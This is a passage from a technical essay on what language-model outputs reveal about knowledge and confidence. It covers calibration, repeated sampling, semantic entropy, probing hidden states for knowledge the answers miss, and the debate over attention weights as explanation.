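| Predict the next toss | Name the more likely side every time | 1 |
| State the chance of heads | Write "60%" | Not relevant, since the answer is a number |
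| Simulate a toss | Pick each side as often as the coin would | 0.6 |

A model asked to predict the flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best by always answering "heads". It would be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it sampled "heads" 60% of the time. A probability of 1 on "heads" therefore reflects a good strategy, not certainty about the coin.

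The probabilities in the story continuation match the coin only if people report tosses as often as they happen, and people tend to leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Simulation is the only request in the table where the token probability ought to equal the chance of heads. But *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' output probabilities often fit an intended distribution poorly. Further training on artificial sampling tasks greatly improved the fit in 12 models, including on kinds of distribution absent from the training data. So how often a model outputs "heads" also depends on whether anybody has trained it to sample.

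Wagner and Abend conclude that it is a "category error" to call it a calibration failure when instruction-tuned models give their answers more probability than their accuracy justifies. The models learned to give the best response, so their probability should concentrate on it. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write down a probability instead, but this method has its own problems.

They apply the same reasoning to Hu and Levy's comparison of direct measurement with prompts. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it there. But if we ask which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get nearly all the probability. Hu and Levy expected these two probabilities to be equal, and the criticism seems right on this point. But it doesn't explain why the models also chose the wrong sentence of a pair more often when prompted,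 since putting more probability on the best answer shouldn't change which answer is best.

The argument also explains the general tendency better than it explains particular models. Preference and reinforcement training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how concentrated the probabilities become. As we saw, the probabilities in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed fairly spread out. Even when training explains a mismatch, the mismatch is still a problem for anyone using the probability to measure confidence.

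### Calibration results

Early results encouraged that use. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it gave to that answer being true. This worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

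*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale.

More recent work suggests that training matters more than scale. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and checked whether each group's probability matched its accuracy. By this measure, even base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and size made no significant difference. The 2022 study may have found an advantage for large models because small ones have trouble with option letters, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

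The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models showed that instruction tuning usually makes calibration worse. Müller and colleagues found that the Mistral models were an exception. They also found much larger calibration errors on tasks that take several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems, than on tasks that mostly test recall of facts. A token probability therefore seems to be a better guide to whether a model can recall a fact than to whether it has made a mistake in its reasoning.

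For reasoning models, the reward may be part of the explanation. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that nearly all successful reinforcement training for reasoning rewards only right answers. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance, and the reward does not discourage high confidence. The paper found that this training harmed calibration, and that adding a reward for accurate stated confidence improved it.

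Developers can also train models to give better-calibrated token probabilities. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, with no human labels, and improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. Calibration therefore differs between versions of one model depending on what its developers rewarded, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

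### Written reasoning and repeated sampling

Models that reason before answering raise a further difficulty. By the time such a model writes its final answer, it has produced a long text that may end with "so the answer must be B". The probability of the next token being B is then close to 1, because the model only has to repeat its conclusion. This probability is conditional on the reasoning, and the model could have reasoned differently. To get the probability of an answer $a$ given only the question $x$, we have to add up over all possible chains of reasoning $r$:

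$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude B and 40% conclude D, and after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to the other. The model appears almost certain in any single chain, but the probability of B given only the question is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

This also helps explain why Nakkiran and colleagues find that written reasoning can make even a base model miscalibrated. On their account, calibration depends on the model predicting the answer in advance, which is hard before it has worked through the problem.

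We can't sum the probabilities over every possible chain, but we can run the model many times and count its answers. Keeling and Street give the example of a model that names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, which suggests that it is about 95% confident in that answer. If it instead named Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher would be about 40%.

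Repeated sampling estimates the same distribution that the output probabilities describe, so it doesn't provide independent evidence. For a one-token answer, the share of samples that give the answer approaches the token's probability as the number of samples grows. If the probability is 0.67, 100 samples will typically produce that answer between 62 and 72 times, which is a less precise estimate of a number we could have read directly. Sampling is useful for long answers, for answers that follow reasoning, and for commercial models that don't show their probabilities.

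The counts also depend on settings outside the model. One of them, top-p, tells the program to sample only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$. Take the earlier example in which "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09:

| Setting | Expected "David" answers in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 67 |
| Temperature 0.5, all tokens | 87 |
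| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 73 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.6 | 100 |

Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all tokens at temperature 1, so that the answer counts follow the distribution the model learned. They add that this only removes a distortion. We still need an explanation of why a model's credence should be reflected in how often it gives an answer.

When the answers are longer than a word, researchers group those with the same meaning before counting. They can then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$,

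$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If the model writes "David Fincher" 50 times, "It was David Fincher" 45 times and "Fincher" 5 times, the entropy over exact wordings is 0.86. All three answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. When the answers name three different directors 40, 35 and 25 times, the semantic entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues have used semantic entropy to detect made-up answers, reasoning that a model that lacks a fact will give a different answer each time.

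Grouping answers by meaning largely solves the problem of competing wordings. But Wagner and Abend ask which group an answer such as "probably heads" should go in, which is the same problem that "probably" raised in the bridge principles. An answer can also be wrong despite low entropy, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every trial.

### Why calibration does not establish credence

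Perfectly calibrated answer probabilities would be useful, since a user could rely on the 90% answers more than on the 60% ones, but they would not show that the model had credences. If a model gets 70% of film questions and 90% of geography questions right, someone who had seen only these totals could label every film answer "70%" and every geography answer "90%". The labels would be perfectly calibrated, but they would come from past results and not from any state of the model.

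Engineers can also improve a model's calibration after training by changing the temperature, which leaves the parameters, where any credences would presumably be, unchanged. Poor calibration doesn't rule out credences either, since overconfident people still have degrees of belief.

Better evidence would show the number behaving as a degree of belief should. Hofweber and colleagues expect a strong belief to be harder to give up than a weak one when new evidence appears. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examines the related question of how confidence responds to different kinds of evidence in the prompt. Models showed high confidence and accuracy when given correct and relevant evidence, and low confidence when given irrelevant evidence. The first result fits a degree of belief, but the second is harder to interpret because irrelevant information should leave a belief unchanged. Low confidence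 would be appropriate only if the model had little reason to be confident to begin with.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test more directly whether there is one state behind the various answers. They infer a single hidden value from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it's useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that predictability generally rises with capability. This partly answers the objection about equivalent questions, because two questions can give different probabilities and still depend on the same underlying value, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings depend on the same temperature. But a value inferred from outputs may be only a convenient summary of them. Researchers would have to look at the hidden states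 to show that the value corresponds to something in the model that helps cause the answers, as Keeling and Street require of a credence.

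## Knowledge that is inside the model but missing from its answers

A model that gives "David Fincher" a very low probability may lack the fact, or it may hold it in a form that doesn't affect its answers. Probes sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own answers do, and several researchers have concluded that models contain more knowledge than their answers show. The apparent size of this gap depends on whether we compare the probe with the model's answers or with its output probabilities, which can contain information that the answers leave out.

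### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take a question $q$ and a list of plausible answers, and let a scoring function $S$ give each answer a number. If $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, the model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in the right order:

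$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr]$$

The full measure averages this share over different wordings of the question. A scoring function is external if it uses only token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a clearly higher average than every external one.

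In one example, they asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
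| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma seems to know very little about this bus when judged by its probability of generating each answer. It does better when asked whether each answer is correct, but it can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranks every pair correctly, but it gives even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being correct. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect knowledge by this definition even if the probe, with a cut-off of 0.5, would reject every answer.

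Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion parameters). They used about 1,700 questions on who married a person, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model grade them. The dataset's correct answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases they added it.

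They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. The training data paired the correct answer to each question with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe could have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer instead of which answer was right.

For every model and type of question, the probe beat all three external scores: the model's probability of generating an answer, that probability corrected for length, and the model's probability of judging the answer correct. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of judging an answer correct, so these models recognise some answers that they rarely generate.

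On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that the model had sampled no correct answer in any wording and gave the correct one a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the sampled answers.

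The definition compares the internal score with every possible external score, but the experiment tried only three, none of them trained on labelled answers. The trained probe ranked answers better than these three common scores did. A better function of the token probabilities might still match it. The study also used only one wording of each question.

### Earlier disagreements between probes and outputs

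In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "yes" a high probability as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". Some earlier researchers had likened such disagreements to lying. Liu and colleagues checked whether this description fits two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

Liu and colleagues call a disagreement between a model's output and a probe confabulation when the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. For example, if the correct answer is "no", the output might give 95% to "yes" while the probe gives 55% to "no". The probe is barely right, and mostly because it is less overconfident. In heterogeneity, the output does better on some questions and the probe on others. They use "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong.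 They take the term from earlier work, and put it in quotation marks because they don't mean to attribute any intention to the models.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their predictions was right 90.5% of the time, so the outputs must have contained some information the probe missed. Confident contradictions were common in only one of the three datasets, a collection of true and false claims. On that dataset, GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and the probe 71.0%. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might change this result considerably.

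They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, so that the model, like the probe, had been trained on labels. Its outputs then beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and lost to it by 1.7 points on the third. At least part of the probes' original advantage evidently came from the labels used to train them.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can also score at chance because it gives the same answer to every question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found this in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters). They gave it 1,200 logic items, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions did follow. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered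 YES to all 1,200 items and so scored 50%.

The logit margin (YES minus NO) nevertheless ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe tested on logical structures absent from its training reached 0.964, so the model's output logits already contained most of what the probe could detect. This information had no effect on the answers because the model answers NO only when the margin is below zero, and every margin was above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

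Four invented margins show how such an offset works:

| Conclusion | Margin | Probability of YES against NO | Answer | Margin minus 3 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | 0.98 | YES | 0.9 | YES |
| Valid | 3.3 | 0.96 | YES | 0.3 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.7 | 0.94 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.1 | 0.89 | YES | −0.9 | NO |

The margins average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the offset is about 4.5 standard deviations. Both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1, but the accuracy is only 50%. Subtracting 3 from every margin keeps the order the same and makes all four answers right. Anyone who saw only the last item's score of 0.89 would conclude that the model was confident in an invalid argument, but 0.89 is unusually low for this model.

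In the real data, the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap, so no threshold can correct every answer. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

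Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01. The items stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after. The examples seem to have helped mainly by moving the margins towards zero, and much less by improving the model's logic.

The researchers tested how general the problem was by varying the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. When the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steeply as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), but the AUC of the margin varied much less. Arbitrary letters caused a different failure in the larger models. In one setting, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a margin AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones, which changing the threshold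 cannot fix.

The offset doesn't come only from preference training making models agreeable. The base version of the smallest model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES to nearly everything, though the 4-billion-parameter base model had almost none.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the probe with the margin helps to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses:

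| Diagnosis | Ranking by logit margin | Ranking by probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Good | Good | Move the threshold |
| Concealment | Near chance | Good | Use the hidden states |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | None, since the probe finds nothing to recover |

"Miscalibration" here means a misplaced threshold, not a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. "Concealment" does not imply that the model is trying to hide anything.

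Real cases can combine miscalibration with concealed knowledge. The logic result for the smallest model is mainly miscalibration, but a small part is concealed knowledge, since the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076. This gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

A second task asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model to follow an ant through a series of moves on a grid and judge a statement about its final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone could not reveal the answer. On long paths the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues interpret as absence of the knowledge. On short paths the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap is larger than any in the logic task, and the choice of threshold cannot explain it. The study's own evidence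 therefore includes a case closer to concealment, on the task with the better control.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also points towards concealment. It used one probe to find the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On benchmarks where models often missed answers that the first probe could find, the two probes relied on clearly different directions in the hidden states. But different directions can still rank items in much the same way. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the direction that determines the margin had a cosine of at most 0.26 with the average difference between valid and invalid items, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the margin direction still separated the items as well as the probe's direction did.

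### What else a probe may pick up

A probe that predicts which answers are right may be relying on features visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Probes on the hidden states predicted which conclusions were correct, but so did a simple classifier that used only ten visible features, such as the answer's length and format. When keyword matching decided which answers counted as correct, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models marked the answers, the classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which were easy to spot from the text.

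*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing the best of four answers. On 39 questions where the four included both right and wrong answers, a probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, picked a right one 35 times.

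Even in the yes-or-no logic task, part of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe still had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. The premises mattered far more when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In that case the probe scored 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model had related the conclusion to its premises.

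Probes for factual truth have other weaknesses. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an influential experiment in which probes separated true statements from false ones, such as "hydrogen has atomic number 1" from "hydrogen has atomic number 34". It largely reproduced the results, but the probes generalised poorly to statements the model itself had generated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. A false answer based on a strong association in the training data can involve much the same internal processing as a true one.

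*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. It points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which a model need not represent. The same hidden states were much better than prompt features at predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer, which is a decision the model makes.

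A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the predictable information missed by a simple baseline the hidden state provides. For example, if a baseline using visible features scores 0.55 and the best possible score is 0.65, a probe that scores 0.60 has recovered half of what was left. If the baseline already scores 0.60, the same probe has added nothing.

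### How far the two results conflict

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their conclusion fits their logic task, but a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves $K$ unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with the model's probability of judging an answer correct, which is close to a logit margin for factual questions.

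The fair comparison is therefore between the probe's lead over that score in *Inside-Out*, which is 14% to 57% in relative terms, and its lead over the margin in the logic task, which is at most 0.076 AUC. The scales differ, but the gap still looks larger for factual questions, especially for Gemma.

The two studies use different tasks, however. A logic item includes everything the model needs in the prompt and requires only a one-word answer. To name the maker of a bus, the model has to recall the name from its weights, and the correct name competes with many others for probability. The model could plausibly lose more information when producing a free answer than when answering yes or no.

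Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, provide some support for treating facts and reasoning separately. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own hidden states predicted this little or no better, probably because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own states were about 5% better at predicting its success on factual questions and no better on mathematics. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about which facts a particular model has stored, although predicting success is not the same as identifying the right answer.

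The gap also varies between models. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a probe beat the model's probability of judging an answer correct by 0.04 to 0.05 AUC in models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The two tied in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had the smallest gap in *Inside-Out*. The gap can also depend on whether the output score is trained. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicted where a model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, trained a baseline on the uncertainty of the model's outputs. The probe beat this baseline by 0.033 AUC, but the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it's unclear which is better.

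A decisive experiment would use the factual questions from *Inside-Out* and train a small classifier on the model's probabilities of generating and of accepting each answer, under several wordings. This classifier would learn from the same 2,000 labelled questions as the probe. Researchers would train another classifier on the visible features of the answers, and repeat the comparison on models of many sizes. If the classifier based on probabilities matched the probe, the knowledge would already have been in the logits, and the original scores would have captured it poorly. If the probe still did better, even among answers of similar length and form, that would be strong evidence that the model has knowledge its output probabilities don't reflect. Researchers could then steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether it produces answers it had never generated.

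### What a low answer probability shows

A low probability may also reflect how the researcher asked the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if, in at least one of two tasks, the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

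GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without written reasoning. Some of this difference arises because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. But most models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to generate the answer, and no worse when they could choose it from a list, which is hard to explain if the fact was missing. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may just need a prompt closer to the text in which the model learned it.

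Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that even reasoning without content helped. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the original length, raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with no reasoning. Relevant content helped more. A short list of related facts from the model's own reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

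If "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.001, the model is very unlikely to give that answer in those words after that prompt. This doesn't by itself show that the fact is missing from the model's weights, because competing wordings or label bias may have lowered the probability, or the prompt may not have triggered recall. The evidence that the fact is missing is much stronger if the model also fails when it can reason first, when it reads a passage leading up to the fact, and when it has to rank Fincher against other directors by logit margin. If a probe still finds the answer, the hidden states contain information about it, whether or not the model can use it.

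## Attention weights as evidence of retrieval

The way attention works doesn't guarantee that a token with a large attention weight has a large influence on the model's answer. Suppose we give a model a long article that names the director of Fight Club and then ask who directed the film. The model answers correctly, and at the end of the question one attention head puts 0.8 of its weight on the director's name. If we conclude from this weight that the model took its answer from the article, we are assuming that the name's large weight gave it a large influence. We would have to assume more to conclude that an answer probability measures belief.

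### Where a head draws from and what it passes on

A head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To find the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. It then applies the softmax function to these scores:

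$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Like next-token probabilities, attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If there are only two positions, each gets a weight of 0.5 whether both score 0 or both score 5. A weight therefore shows how well a position matches the query compared with the other positions, but not whether it matches well.

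The value vectors play no part in this calculation. The head uses them afterwards, when it adds them up in proportion to the weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys thus determine where a head draws from, while values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. To see how much position $j$ contributes to a particular answer $y$, we can take the dot product of its part of the output with $u_y$, the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of $y$:

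$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

The following invented numbers show how far weight and contribution can differ:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect on the answer's logit at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fight" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "Club" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |

"Club" has a quarter of the weight of "Fight" but contributes 7.5 times as much to the answer's logit. If its effect were −3 instead of 3, it would lower the logit by 0.60, but its attention weight would still be 0.2, because attention weights are never negative.

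Even $\phi$ covers only a head's direct effect on the logit. Later layers also process the head's output and may strengthen or cancel that effect. In addition, after a few layers, the hidden state at "Club" contains information from earlier positions, so a head that attends to "Club" may be drawing on "Fight" or on the previous sentence.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before large language models came into wide use. They often displayed the weights as a heat map over a text and presented the highlighted words as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models that classified texts, answered questions about them or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Most of these models used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and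 updates a hidden state at each step. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states into one vector, and the output layer used that vector to make a prediction.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

To test the first expectation, they compared attention's ranking of words with rankings by two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in the word's input, and the other was the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. For film reviews,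 attention's correlation was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with deletion. The gradient and deletion agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

They then kept the rest of each trained model fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction for this review by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so singling out either one because of its weight is misleading.

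The recurrent network may partly explain this. Its hidden state at each word also contains information about the neighbouring words, so it may matter little which position the attention layer draws on. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. The film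 reviews averaged 179 tokens and the model output a single number, so it was unsurprising that many sets of weights led to the same output.

They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions that gave every position the same weight. On one set of news articles, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so manipulating the weights there could reveal little about whether attention explains anything. On hospital notes about patients who might have diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

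In another test, they gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an "adversary", a complete model that made similar predictions to the original with attention weights as different as possible, and tried its weights too:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia | F1, film reviews |
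|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights helped the classifier more than the weights the classifier learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on the anaemia notes, where they worked as well as the recurrent model's.

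The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task. But a word can matter for the task in general without affecting a particular prediction, and Jain and Wallace's results are still a reason not to infer from a word's attention weight alone that it affected that prediction.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

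Today's language models have hundreds or thousands of heads in many layers, so we can't assume that results from models with a single attention layer apply to them. In particular, we would have to measure the correlations again. The type of attention is probably not an obstacle, since Jain and Wallace got similar results with the dot-product scores that transformers use.

The argument from alternative weights applies to transformers as well as recurrent networks. If a head's value vectors have 128 entries and it draws on 1,000 positions, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies. They argue that the model computes one particular set, and that changing the weights by hand doesn't show that another model would have learned the alternative. Transformers also mix information between words in their earlier attention layers, as recurrent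 networks do when they read.

The finding that some models work equally well with uniform attention is much less likely to apply to transformers. In those models, a recurrent network had already carried information from word to word. In a transformer, only attention does this, so the model needs attention as a whole, although it may still work well without any single head.

Attention weights also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident. They tested recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and models that answer questions about images, two of which were transformers. Removing the most-attended input made the model more confident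 in 31% of cases on a set of reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images.

One review in their study mentioned both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. Attention can mark both phrases as important, but it can't show that "good service" counted against the prediction. When the researchers multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. For almost every method they tested, adding layers to the text classifiers made these errors more common. This is some reason for concern about deep transformers, but the study included no models that generate text.

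### Attention sinks

Attention heads in language models often put most of their weight on the first token, which may be just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such positions attention sinks. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The value vector of a sink is usually small, so a head that puts 95% of its weight there adds little to the hidden state. A large weight on the first token is therefore not evidence that the model relies on that token's content.

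Besides absorbing spare weight, a sink can cancel part of what the other tokens contribute, according to *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026). In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the first token's value vector tended to point away from the other value vectors (average cosine about −0.2), while the others tended to point in a similar direction to one another (about 0.2).

Suppose that value vectors were single numbers, −0.5 for the sink and 2 for the only other token. With a weight of 0.6 on the sink, the head's output is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.5. With a weight of 0.8, the output is 0, and with a weight of 1, it is −0.5. The output is closest to zero at a weight below 1, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed the same pattern in Llama.

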